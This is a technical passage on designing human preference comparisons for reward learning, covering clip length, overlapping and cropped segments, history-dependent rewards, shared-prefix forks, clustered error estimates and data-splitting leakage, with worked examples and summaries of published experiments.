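The bound assumes a Markov reward, which is its most important limitation when rewards depend on history. In the earlier example, 25-step clips were too short to show the key pickup, and more labels would not reduce the resulting error. A bound for history-dependent rewards would therefore need a third term for dependence longer than L, and that term would not shrink as N grows.

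We can estimate when lengthening the clips to remove the third term is worthwhile. Suppose the term is a constant b for clips of up to 37 steps and disappears at 38. (This favors the 38-step clips, since a random one rarely covers both events.) At N = 1,000, moving from the best length to 38 steps raises the original bound from 3.39 to 3.85, so the change helps only if b is more than about 0.45. At N = 10,000, the bound rises by only 0.01, so the change helps even if b is very small.

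By the same calculation, the 67-step clips that show whether the agent ever picked up the key raise the bound by 47% at N = 1,000 and by 24% at N = 10,000. With a small budget, a caption stating whether the agent has the key starts to look like a good alternative, provided that the designer already suspects the key matters.

### Experiments that change the length of the clips

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried segment lengths from 5 to 40 in steps of 5, at six viewing budgets from one sixteenth to twice that of their main experiment. Averaged over 4,000 random seeds, the best length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts.

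This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the scale is far larger than that of a human study. The main budget was 90,000 steps per policy update, equal to 45 pairs of complete trajectories or 2,250 pairs of 20-step clips. With 50 votes on each pair of clips and 100 updates, one training run uses more than 11 million votes. The simulated labeler also based its guess about the future on what happened next in the recording, which a person watching a clip would not know.

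In a separate test, they trained the language model GPT-J to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the labeler. One algorithm compared single sentences, and two others compared complete passages. When the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the sentence-based algorithm learned faster and the other two learned more slowly. Toxicity is a favourable case for short segments because a reader can often judge it one sentence at a time. A labeler who saw only single sentences could not detect contradictions between them.

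An earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They generated 30 small grid worlds and cut segments of 1 to 20 steps from random behaviour. For each length, they created sets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons, learned a reward from each set, and counted the worlds in which the best policy for that reward was close to optimal. They measured the rank correlation between segment length and success, where 1 means longer segments always did better and 0 means no relationship.

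They repeated this with two kinds of simulated labeler, one that compares partial returns and one that compares regret, which is how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. Each learning algorithm used the same model as the labeler that produced its data.

| Labeler compares | Noise in the answers | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | None | 0.80 |
| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 |
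| Regret | None | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 |

Longer segments therefore helped clearly in the first row but only slightly in the last, where the improvement was too small to see in the plotted results. The correlation in the first row is probably high because noise-free answers about single steps reveal only their order. They show that reaching the goal is better than an ordinary move, but not whether it is worth ten ordinary moves. Comparisons of longer segments can show this because they compare sums of rewards. When the answers are noisy, their probabilities also indicate how much better one step is than another, so longer segments have less to add.

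Knox and colleagues kept the number of comparisons the same at every length, which gave the longer segments a large advantage in viewing time. A set of 3,000 comparisons contains 6,000 steps at length 1 and 120,000 at length 20. A designer could use those 120,000 steps for 60,000 one-step comparisons instead. The experiment shows that a longer segment can be more useful than a shorter one, but not that it is 20 times as useful. Its rewards were also Markov, so the results don't include any benefit from seeing distant events together.

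Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) varied segment length in *PAWS* while keeping the total number of steps roughly constant. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, they used 10,000 comparisons for 64-step segments, 20,000 for 32-step segments and so on. A model learned from these comparisons to score each step, so that the preferred segment should have the higher total. They then trained policies by imitation in two ways. One copied high-scoring steps more strongly. The other, which is the PAWS method, copied every step in a segment more strongly if the segment's total was high.

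With single-step scores, performance fell sharply as soon as segments were longer than one step, and most of the fall happened by about 16 steps. With segment totals, performance was much more stable. The model had learned enough from the comparisons to rank segments but not enough to identify which steps were responsible. For example, a three-step segment with a total of 3 could have step scores of 3, 0 and 0 or 1, 1 and 1, and the prediction for the comparison would be the same.

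One-step segments did well in this test partly because the simulated labeler was an expert policy that could rate a single action. Taranovic and colleagues point out that, in practice, such short segments do not give enough context for a reliable judgment.

### Experiments that change how the labels are used

The experiments above varied the length of the clips shown to the labeler. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the scoring model once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and then varied only the length of the segments in the imitation step. The average success rate over the ten tasks fell from 78.2% with 64-step segments to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. In a related test with the same number of comparisons and the same type of model, single-step scores gave a success rate of 63%.

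These figures show that a designer who collects labels on long clips can lose much of the labels' value by later relying on scores for short stretches. The usual method does this when it fits a reward model to comparisons of segments and then rewards an agent one step at a time. The figures are not evidence that people should judge 64-step clips, since the labels were identical in every condition.

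Keeping segments whole avoids the problem only for some purposes. PAWS gives every step in a segment the same weight, which worked well here because each segment came from a single policy and was likely to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect it to work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. If an agent fetches the key, wanders for 20 steps and then reaches the treasure, the method would encourage the wandering as much as the useful steps. It also would not show that the treasure's value depends on the key. The method recovered the expert's preferences only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between the expert's ordering of segments and the trained policy's, compared with 0.05 for single-step scores.

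Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, report a large advantage for labels that cover a whole trajectory. A program measures the robot's speed in each successful recording and assigns the recording to one of four speed classes, so no labeler has to watch or compare recordings. The policy learns to imitate the recordings with the class as an extra input, so that a user can later request the fastest class. After each round of training, the robot makes 300 new attempts, and the successful ones are added to the data.

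The standard method gives a trajectory one label. An alternative labels each decision from the speed in a window of eight steps on either side, and a hybrid uses both labels. Since some stages of a task are naturally slower than others, the program compared the short windows only with windows from a similar stage. The results after the last round were:

| Label covers | Success on Square | Speed on Square (mm per step) | Success on Transport |
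|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 84.3% | 6.08 | 13.3% |
| Short window | 48.0% | 4.80 | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 5.07 | 4.0% |

Whole-trajectory labels did better on Square, a one-arm insertion task, even on speed, which the short-window labels measured directly. Kang and colleagues suggest that the short-window labels still partly reflected the stage of the task, and that a policy can improve a local score without getting closer to finishing. The 36-point gap is too large to come from chance in the 300 attempts, but each condition had only one training run, so another run could give a different gap.

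The reason for this result is what makes it useful for a comparison study. The value of a quick movement depends on whether it helps complete the task, and a 17-step window may not show that. The result is weaker evidence about the drawbacks of longer clips, because the program measured each trajectory exactly, without errors of judgment. Its measurements are closer to the exact totals in Du and colleagues' work, where long segments did little harm, than to a person's choice between two clips.

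### How long people take to answer

All these experiments used simulated or computed labels when they varied clip length. Taranovic and colleagues collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people, but used them to compare learning methods, not clip lengths. The most direct evidence here on how length affects human labelers comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between clips of one to two seconds. People took three to five seconds on average to answer.

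Christiano and colleagues found that very short clips saved little time because people needed a while to understand the situation. For longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which answer time grew in proportion to length. On the robot tasks, they also tested single frames with simulated labels and found that single frames would require significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

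These findings fit with the experiment by Knox and colleagues, in which longer segments did better for the same number of comparisons. They also show where the N/2L rule fails. As an illustration, if an answer takes two seconds plus one second for each second of clip, clips of one to two seconds take three to four seconds to answer, which is close to the measured range.

| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers per hour | Seconds of behaviour judged per hour, both clips |
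|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| 1 s | 3 s | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 2 s | 4 s | 900 | 3,600 |
| 10 s | 12 s | 300 | 6,000 |

Shortening clips from 1 second to 0.5 gives only 20% more answers, whereas N/2L predicts twice as many. Lengthening them from 1 second to 10 reduces the number of answers by a factor of four, whereas N/2L predicts a factor of ten. Over this range, the number of answers people give depends less on clip length than N/2L predicts.

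In earlier work, Akrour and colleagues asked people to judge whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead and collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. The tasks also differed, so clip length does not account for the whole difference in time per comparison.

Short clips can also make comparisons less accurate. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect this was because short clips of the game are confusing. Across the Atari games, they found it easier to compare longer clips, which give more context. If a clip is very long, though, the labeler may forget earlier events by the end.

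Timings from robots and Atari games may not carry over to another task. A designer can run a pilot on the new task, giving a few labelers clips of two or three lengths and recording how long each answer takes and how often they give the same answer when a pair is repeated. If an answer takes 4 seconds at 20 steps and 7 seconds at 50, an hour of labeling gives 900 comparisons at 20 steps and 514 at 50. A designer relying on the N/2L rule would have expected a fall from 900 to 360, and might have rejected clips long enough to show the dependence.

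## Overlapping segments and mixed lengths

Steps that two clips share cancel when a labeler compares them, so overlap can remove much of the clutter in a long clip. For example, two 50-step clips from one trajectory might cover steps 17 to 66 and steps 18 to 67. They share 49 steps, so the choice depends only on step 17, which is only in the first clip, and step 67, which is only in the second. If the agent picks up the key at step 30 and reaches the treasure at step 67, the second clip is worth 1 more, and a labeler with β = 1 chooses it with probability 0.73.

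In general, let r(t) be the reward at step t, given everything that happened before it, and let S(t) be the partial return of the L-step clip that starts at step t. Then

S(t+1) − S(t) = r(t+L) − r(t).

The identity holds only if the labeler knows what happened before each clip. Otherwise, the labeler may value the same treasure step differently in a clip that starts at step 30, with the pickup, than in one that starts at step 31, so the shared steps may not cancel.

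Two 50-step clips that start at steps 17 and 18 differ only in steps 17 and 67, so a labeler who adds up rewards perfectly would give the same answer if shown only those two steps. The 50-step clips help when a single frame is too short to judge, but the labeler has to watch 100 steps to compare two, and may not notice a difference of one frame at each end. Shifting the second clip by 10 steps instead of one makes the difference easier to see, but the answer then depends on 20 steps.

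Overlap also increases the number of different questions that one trajectory can supply. A 100-step trajectory has 100 rewards. If we ignore a constant added to all of them, 99 differences remain to be found. With 20-step clips, unlimited answers determine this many:

| New clip starts every | Clips | Differences determined | Differences missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (no overlap) | 5 | 4 | 95 |
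| 10 steps | 9 | 8 | 91 |
| 1 step | 81 | 80 | 19 |

Assmus and colleagues cut their trajectories into non-overlapping segments of one length, as in the first row of the table. This limits them less than you would expect from the table, because they assume a Markov reward and also compare segments from different trajectories.

### Patterns that one clip length cannot show

Even with a clip starting at every step, 19 differences are missing, because rewards that repeat every L steps, so that r(t+L) = r(t), give every L-step clip the same partial return.

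Suppose the rewards are 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1 and so on, and the clips are 3 steps long. The partial returns are:

- 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for a clip that starts at step 1;
- −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 for a clip that starts at step 2;
- −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 for a clip that starts at step 3.

The labeler chooses at random every time, as if no step had any reward. This could happen with a walking robot. If each clip lasts a whole number of strides, comparisons within the trajectory cannot show which part of the stride is good.

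Clips of 4 steps expose the pattern. Their partial returns are 2, −1 and −1 for the same three starts, so the labeler prefers the first clip to the second with probability 0.95. But 4-step clips cannot expose a pattern that repeats every 4 steps, such as 3, −1, −1, −1. Clips of 6 steps would not expose the original pattern, because anything that repeats every 3 steps also repeats every 6.

### Combining two lengths

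A pattern that neither 3-step nor 4-step clips can show must repeat every 3 steps and every 4 steps. In a long enough trajectory, only a constant does both. The same is true for any two consecutive lengths L and L + 1. The reward at step t must equal the rewards at steps t + L and t + L + 1, so the rewards at those two steps are equal. Since this holds for every t, all rewards from step L + 1 onwards are the same. If there are at least L of those steps, the earlier rewards also have that value, because the pattern repeats every L steps.

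For other pairs of lengths, the result follows from the Fine–Wilf theorem. Rankin (2009) explains in *Fine-Wilf graphs and the generalized Fine-Wilf theorem* that a sequence of at least p + q − g steps that repeats every p steps and every q steps must also repeat every g steps, where g is the greatest common divisor of p and q. If the clip lengths L1 and L2 have no common factor greater than 1, then g is 1, and the sequence must be constant if the trajectory has at least L1 + L2 − 1 steps.

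For lengths 3 and 4, the minimum is 6 steps. Five steps are not enough, because with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, every 3-step clip and every 4-step clip has a partial return of 1. For lengths 50 and 51, the minimum is 100 steps. Lengths 50 and 60 are a poor choice, because no comparison between clips of equal length would reveal a pattern that repeats every 10 steps.

The designer has to compare clips of unequal length to find the constant. A 4-step clip and a 3-step clip that both start at step 1 differ only by r(4). In the example r(4) is 2, so the labeler chooses the longer clip with probability 0.88. If every reward were 1 higher, the probability would be 0.95. Repeating this one comparison enough times determines the constant for the whole trajectory. The constant matters when the agent can end an episode early, because adding 0.1 to every step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode,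 while subtracting 0.1 encourages it to finish sooner.

This works only if the labeler adds up rewards. If every step is worth 1, a labeler who adds will choose the 4-step clip with probability 0.73, while one who judges clips by their average quality will choose it half the time. The second labeler's answers would not determine the constant.

### When every step has its own history

With a Markov reward, repeated visits to a state reduce the blind spot. Suppose states A, B and C have rewards 2, −1 and −1, and the agent cycles through them in order. Every 3-step clip then sums to 0. If the agent once stays at A for an extra step, the clip A, A, B sums to 3, which shows that the states' rewards differ. The extra step can occur in a different trajectory, because a state's reward is the same everywhere.

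With a history-dependent reward, the second visit to A may have a different reward from the first because its past is different, so learning one value does not determine the other. An environment with 100 positions and 4 actions has at most 400 unknown rewards if they are Markov, and at most 800 if they depend on a two-node memory such as "no key" and "key". With no limit on the memory, each of the 10,000 steps in 100 trajectories of 100 steps could have its own reward, apart from steps at which two trajectories have identical pasts. Assumptions about the size of the memory therefore help limit the number of unknown rewards, much as repeated visits do for a Markov reward.

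Shifted clips share steps that have the same history, so each shared step must have the same reward in both clips. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens without this constraint. It proves that if no state-action pair occurs twice in the data and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best fit to the labels gives +1 to every step of each preferred clip and −1 to every step of each rejected one. These rewards fit every label but contain no information about which step mattered.

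Despite this, agents trained on such rewards averaged a higher score (65) than agents trained on a fitted reward model (56) across nine locomotion datasets, with simulated labels on 20-step clips. Agents trained on the true rewards averaged 85.

Xu and colleagues then tested clips that appear in several comparisons, which they call overlapped trajectories. A clip that wins three comparisons and loses one gets a reward of 0.5 on each step, the average of its four labels. This average is no longer the best fit, but agents trained on it still learned more efficiently than agents trained on the reward model. In a second test, each pair of clips received 10 labels, and the simple method did at least as well as the reward model on both datasets.

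They suggest that their rewards keep more information because the gap between preferred and rejected clips is 1.6 to 1.9, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the reward model. A large gap is weak evidence for this, since the method gives the same +1 to a clip that barely wins and one that wins easily. The experiments also reused whole clips instead of shifting them, so they did not test whether overlapping clips can locate the rewarded step.

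### Clips that end at the same event

A designer can also use overlap by keeping the end of the clip fixed and moving the start back. For a treasure at step 67, the clips could start at steps 60, 50, 40 and so on, all ending at step 67. Unlike shifted clips, these nested clips are useful because the labeler does not know the earlier context.

Suppose the labeler values the treasure step at 0.6 when the pickup is out of view and at 1 when it is visible. Clips starting at steps 31 to 67 are worth 0.6, and clips starting at step 30 or earlier are worth 1. The jump between 31 and 30 suggests that something at step 30 matters. If there is only one jump, the designer can find it by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most seven starting points. Each starting point needs about 100 answers, because a difference of 0.4 moves the probability only from 0.50 to 0.60.

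But the jump has a second explanation, because each newly shown step brings a reward of its own. The labeler might value treasure at 0.6 with or without a key, and value the pickup itself at 0.4. The clip that starts at step 30 would again be worth 1. If G(s) is the perceived partial return of a clip that starts at step s, then

G(s) − G(s+1) = reward of step s + change in the perceived rewards of later steps.

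Nested clips can be used to estimate only the sum of the two terms. More answers would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each term.

Asking people to judge only the final event removes the first term, if they can ignore the rest. *Context Does Matter* (2024) describes such an experiment, where annotators rated one response in a dialogue after seeing different amounts of the earlier conversation. Without the earlier turns, they were more likely to rate the response as relevant, because they had no evidence against it and relied on assumptions about what the user had asked. Similarly, a labeler who sees an agent reach the treasure may assume that it has the key. The change in rating then measures the labeler's wrong guess as well as the effect of the key.

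### Overstated confidence

A designer can cut many overlapping clips from a few trajectories, but people's judgments of those clips are not independent evidence about how they value the behaviour in general. If the agent's approach to the treasure is unusually clumsy, every clip that contains it will look worse.

Suppose a study tests whether labelers prefer treasure after a key pickup to treasure without one. It collects 20 answers on overlapping clips from each of 50 matched pairs of trajectories, 1,000 in total. Of these answers, 54% favour the key. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points and the 95% interval would run from 51% to 57%, which excludes 50%.

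To correct for grouping, we can multiply the variance by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish:

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The 1,000 answers are worth about 208 independent ones, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the interval runs from 47% to 61%. The study no longer shows a preference for the key.

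The true ρ is rarely known in advance, but a clustered standard error can estimate the correction from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes it as a sliding scale. If answers within a group always agree, each group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the ordinary standard error applies. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this method. With 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

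*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) measured the problem for programs that recognise human activities from overlapping stretches of sensor data. In simulations of two equally accurate programs, a test that treated the stretches as independent wrongly found a difference 5.4% of the time with no overlap, 8.5% with 50% overlap and 16.9% with 75%. On real recordings, 75% overlap gave almost four times as many predictions but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. Each extra clip in a comparison study takes a labeler's time, whereas an extra prediction from a program takes almost no computation.

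The right grouping depends on whom or what the claim covers. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, the naive test of claims about people who were not in the data had a false-positive rate of 72%. Correcting for the correlation between neighbouring stretches lowered the rate only to 66%, while averaging within each person before testing lowered it to 5.5%. Comparisons of behaviour need to be grouped by source trajectory to support claims about new trajectories, and by labeler as well to support claims about new labelers. A comparison between clips from two trajectories belongs to both trajectories' groups.

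### Splitting the data

The same overlap can make a reward model look better than it is. Clips of length L that start s steps apart share (L − s)/L of their steps, so 50-step clips that start one step apart share 98% of their steps. If the designer shuffles these clips and holds out a fifth for testing, nearly every test clip will have a near-copy in the training set.

The effect on measured accuracy can be large. In a worked example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), with 30 subjects and 20 EEG-like recordings from each, a random split gave 97% accuracy, while holding out one whole subject at a time gave 71%.

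For history-dependent rewards, the leak can also hide the failure the study is meant to detect. A memoryless model might learn to recognize the good treasure steps in trajectory 12 from the agent's exact position. It would then predict the held-out answers from trajectory 12 correctly without using the key.

*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) avoids near-copies by dividing each recording into separate chunks and assigning whole chunks to training or testing before cutting them into clips. When rewards depend on distant events, each chunk should be a whole trajectory, because a shorter chunk can separate the treasure from the pickup.

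Each comparison uses two clips, which can come from trajectories on opposite sides of the train-test split. If the designer pairs clips at random and then assigns 80% of trajectories to training, about 64% of pairs fall entirely in training and 4% entirely in testing. The designer has to discard the other 32%, which mix the two. Splitting the trajectories first and pairing clips only within each set avoids this.

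### Cropping labeled clips

Some methods create overlapping clips after the labeler has answered. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) takes a labeled pair of 60-step clips, keeps a random run of 45 to 55 steps from each, and trains the reward model as if the original answer applied to the shorter pair. The two shorter clips have the same length but can start at different points. The method assumes that a person's preference would stay the same if the clips were slightly shifted and shortened.

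In tests with simulated labels, cropping improved learning on a walking task with 100 comparisons and on two robot-arm tasks. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further, making 20 crops of 35 to 45 steps from each labeled pair of 50-step segments. It reports that this usually helped, but not always.

Cropping suits walking, because a robot that walks well for 60 steps probably walks well for most runs of 45. But when the reward depends on an earlier key pickup, a crop can remove the reason for the label. Suppose two 60-step clips both show a treasure step at position 42, but only the first shows a pickup, at position 5, so the labeler prefers it. With the crop lengths from *SURF*, about half the random crops of that clip lose the pickup, while all of them keep the treasure. The model then trains on pairs in which both clips show treasure without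 a pickup, but the first is still marked as better.

If C is more than half of H, every crop of length C from a clip of length H includes positions H − C + 1 to C. For H = 60 and a shortest crop of 45, those are positions 16 to 45. A dependence is sure to survive cropping only if both events fall within those 30 steps, so its lag can be at most 29. For 35-step crops of 50-step clips, the limit is 19. Feeding the whole clip to the model and summing the rewards over only the cropped part would preserve the model's memory of the pickup, but the original answer might still be wrong for the shorter sum.

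*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) cuts videos of successful robot tasks short and relabels them as partial progress on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI model checks each label against the video and rejects those that do not fit. Including these clips in training reduced the average error from 1.08 points to 0.85 on the full benchmark. On recordings from separate robot evaluations, which contain natural failures, the error barely changed (0.813 without the clips and 0.806 with them). Much of the gain may therefore come from the benchmark's artificially generated examples.

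Labels of this kind rise as the video plays, so a model could learn to reward elapsed time. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 robotic reward models and found that their moment-by-moment scores followed the recording's progression more closely than the actual state of the task. Before reusing answers on crops, a designer can ask labelers to judge a few hundred of the cropped pairs, including some that cut off a suspected earlier event, and count how often the new answers match the original ones.

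## Comparing trajectories that share a beginning

When two clips overlap, the shared steps cancel only if the labeler knows what happened before each clip. Trajectories that are identical from step 1 up to a fork avoid this problem, because every shared step has the same past in both. The labeler's choice then depends only on what happens after the fork.

### What cancels

Let p be the shared prefix, and let u and v be the two suffixes. R(p) is the reward earned in the prefix, and S(u | p) is the reward earned in u when it follows p. The two trajectories have totals of R(p) + S(u | p) and R(p) + S(v | p), so the difference between them is

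D_p(u, v) = S(u | p) − S(v | p).

Suppose two 100-step trajectories, u and v, share their first 60 steps and fork at step 61. The agent picks up the key at step 31, 30 steps before the fork. In u it spends step 71 at the treasure, which is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. In v it spends that step at a rest spot, which is worth 0.5 either way. No other step after the fork earns anything, so D is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A labeler with β = 2 chooses u with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Rewards from before the fork don't affect this probability, because they are the same in both trajectories.

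Unlimited answers to this question identify βD, and therefore which suffix is better after p. Adding a third suffix, w, in which the agent earns nothing, also lets us test whether the labeler follows the logistic model. The rest spot should beat w 73% of the time, and the treasure should beat w 88% of the time, because the log-odds of 1 and 1 add to 2. If the treasure beats w only 75% of the time, the labeler is not comparing sums as the model assumes.

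The prefix cancels only if the labeler gives it the same value in both trajectories. Someone who sees the agent fetch the key and then go to the rest spot may decide that fetching the key was a waste of time and rate that trajectory lower. We can count this penalty as part of v, but then D measures more than the values of the treasure and the rest spot.

### What the answers leave open

Shared-prefix comparisons give no information about R(p), the worth of the prefix itself, or about any effect of the past that changes the value of every suffix following p by the same amount c(p). Both R(p) and c(p) cancel from D_p(u, v).

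The two reward rules below differ in this way. Under the second rule, having the key takes 0.8 off the value of every suffix.

| What the agent does | Value after the fork, rule 1 | Value after the fork, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key, then goes to the treasure | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fetches the key, then goes to the rest spot | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Skips the key, then goes to the treasure | 0 | 0 |
| Skips the key, then goes to the rest spot | 0.5 | 0.5 |

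Under both rules, the treasure beats the rest spot by 0.5 if the agent has the key and loses by 0.5 if it doesn't. Comparisons after the fork therefore can't show which rule is right, however many there are. But an agent that has already reached the fork doesn't need to know, because under either rule it should go to the treasure if it has the key and to the rest spot if it doesn't.

An agent that has not yet decided whether to fetch the key needs to know which rule applies. If the detour reduces the reward by 0.2, fetching the key and going to the treasure is worth 0.8 under rule 1 and 0 under rule 2. Skipping the key and resting is worth 0.5 under both. The agent should therefore fetch the key under rule 1 and skip it under rule 2. The decision also depends on the detour's penalty, which is part of R(p), so comparisons after the fork cannot reveal it either.

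The designer can fill both gaps by comparing two trajectories that split earlier, before the agent turns towards the key. In the first, the agent fetches the key and goes to the treasure, and in the second, it skips the key and rests. With β = 2, a labeler chooses the first trajectory 65% of the time under rule 1 and 27% under rule 2.

A study needs few of these earlier forks. Suppose it has four prefixes with five suffixes each, which makes 20 trajectories. If one trajectory is the baseline, the study has to find 19 differences in value. Comparisons within the four groups determine 16 of them, and three comparisons that link the groups determine the rest.

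### Why one prefix cannot show that the past matters

A 73% preference for the treasure over the rest spot after a key pickup does not show that the key made the treasure valuable, because a Markov reward of 1 for the treasure and 0.5 for the rest spot predicts the same percentage.

Such a reward exists for almost any single comparison. If a state-action pair occurs n more times in u than in v, giving that pair a reward of D/n and everything else 0 makes the total rewards of the two suffixes differ by exactly D.

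The exception is a pair of suffixes that contain exactly the same state-action pairs in a different order. Suppose an agent without the key starts at a crossroads. One 20-step loop passes through the key zone and returns to the crossroads, and another passes through the treasure and returns. Every Markov reward gives the same total to "key loop, then treasure loop" and "treasure loop, then key loop", so it predicts a 50% preference. Under the true rule the first order earns 1 and the second earns 0, so a labeler with β = 2 chooses the first 88% of the time. (A labeler who gives extra weight to the last thing they saw would also favour the first order, whether or not the key matters.)

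In the loop test, though, the key is in the suffix. If the key is in the shared prefix p, comparing suffixes after p alone cannot show that the key matters, because a reward whose memory starts at the fork can give each suffix the value it has after p. The designer has to change the prefix and keep the suffixes the same. The next section covers this kind of comparison.

### Where to put the fork

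A comparison measures what the treasure is worth to an agent with the key only if the fork comes after the pickup at step 31 and before the agent commits to the treasure. If the fork comes earlier, one option may include the key and the other may not, so the comparison reflects both the downside of the detour and the value of the treasure. If it comes after step 71, both options include the treasure and its reward cancels out.

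Within that range, a later fork leaves fewer steps after it that could explain the labeler's answer, but it also gives the agent less time to do anything different. For example, a fork at step 70 is too late if the rest spot is ten steps away.

*BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) chooses where to fork an attempt by searching backwards from its end. It trains language-model agents that answer questions through a series of searches, with a reward based only on the final answer. The method cuts a finished attempt near the end and has the agent continue from the cut. It keeps the new continuation only if one of the two attempts succeeds and the other fails. For hard questions and failed attempts, it moves the cut back one step at a time until it finds such a pair or uses up its budget.

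In a preliminary test, they cut attempts just before the final answer and generated 32 continuations from each cut. The share of questions with at least one correct answer was 10% to 25% higher with 32 continuations than with one. Continuations that split this late can therefore still lead to different outcomes, although the best of 32 tries is weak evidence of how often two random continuations would differ.

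Agents trained with the full method gave exactly correct answers to 42.2% of questions on average across four benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the best earlier method. For tasks of up to 50 steps, checking every possible cut took too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues divided each attempt into four equal parts and moved back one part at a time. This version succeeded on 93.6% of a set of text-based household tasks, compared with 77.6% for an otherwise similar method without forks.

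In the key example, the fork that a backward search finds depends on how the original attempt ended. If the agent fetched the key and reached the treasure, the search would probably stop at a late fork where another continuation misses the treasure, before getting back to the pickup. If the agent reached the treasure without the key, late continuations would fail too, so the search would have to go back to a point where the agent still has time to fetch it. A designer who wants comparisons that include the pickup should therefore start from failed attempts.

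Failed attempts can supply many useful forks. In *EgoVine* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents practise household tasks in simulated worlds built from annotated videos. A search from 487 situations that agents had reached found a way to finish the task in 401 of them. Of those 401, 200 came from attempts that had failed.

Zhao and colleagues' method also estimates the missing value of the prefix. It scores each prefix by the average outcome of its continuations, then compares that score with those of other prefixes on the same question. This works because each outcome has a numerical score. A designer who has only choices between suffixes needs to use the earlier forks described above.

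The designer of a human study also doesn't know the outcomes in advance, so the search needs a substitute, such as a provisional reward model fitted to pilot answers. If that model has no memory, the search may miss the very forks it is meant to find, because the model would not score a trajectory without the key as a failure.

Another approach is to ask for comparisons while the agent is acting. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), people chose between possible actions in a driving task. One of the simpler rules tested there triggers a question whenever estimates of the best action's value vary by more than a set threshold. The two options share the same history up to the present, and nobody has to rewind the environment. But if the treasure is ten steps away, a person choosing between single actions has to predict whether the agent will reach it.

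### How to make two endings from one beginning

In a simulator, the designer can save the state at step 61, run one suffix, restore the state and run the other. The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the agent's speed and the position of every object.

The restored state may also have to include the agent's memory. The *EgoVine* simulator restores the state of the world, the information visible to the agent, and the number of steps remaining. Cheng and colleagues point out that two paths can lead to the same physical state but leave the agent with different information. If the designer restores only the position of an agent that has fetched the key, the agent may go back for another one, and the labeler will see a strange suffix.

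For a language-model agent, the saved prefix is the text of its earlier actions and their results, and the agent continues from there. This text is enough when the agent only reads from a fixed collection of documents. If the agent has edited files or sent messages, the designer has to restore those as well, or the second suffix will start in an environment that the first has changed.

A physical robot can't return to an exact earlier state, but a learned model of the environment can predict what would have happened if it had acted differently. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) use such a model to generate comparisons in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. At each step, the robot's planner proposes many action sequences from the current state, predicts where each would lead, and uses the most promising ones to generate better proposals. At one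 random step in each episode, the researchers save some of these predicted trajectories, and they ask people to compare pairs of them. The pairs take almost no extra computation because the planner has already produced them, and the robot never has to carry out the bad ones.

The questions begin at the current state, so they leave out the past. To test for an effect of the key, the designer would have to play the recorded prefix before the predicted suffixes. A model that predicts the next state from only the current state and action is good enough if the key changes only the reward. If the key also opens a door, the model may show the agent walking through a door that should be locked. Small prediction errors can also build up over a 40-step suffix, so that the labeler judges something that could not happen.

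### Continuing from the chosen option

Basu and colleagues (2019) designed sequences of questions in which the continuation the labeler chooses becomes part of the next question's prefix. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives an example from driving. The labeler first watches a clip that sets the scene, such as another car cutting in. They then choose between two continuations of that clip, and finally between two continuations of the one they chose.

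The hidden state here is the labeler's mood. A labeler who has just watched their own car brake for an aggressive driver may become frustrated and prefer to block the next car that tries to merge. If every question starts from scratch, this change in preference looks like noise. The chained questions keep the clip and the later choice together. The model has a separate reward function for each mood and estimates how the last clip changes the probability of each mood.

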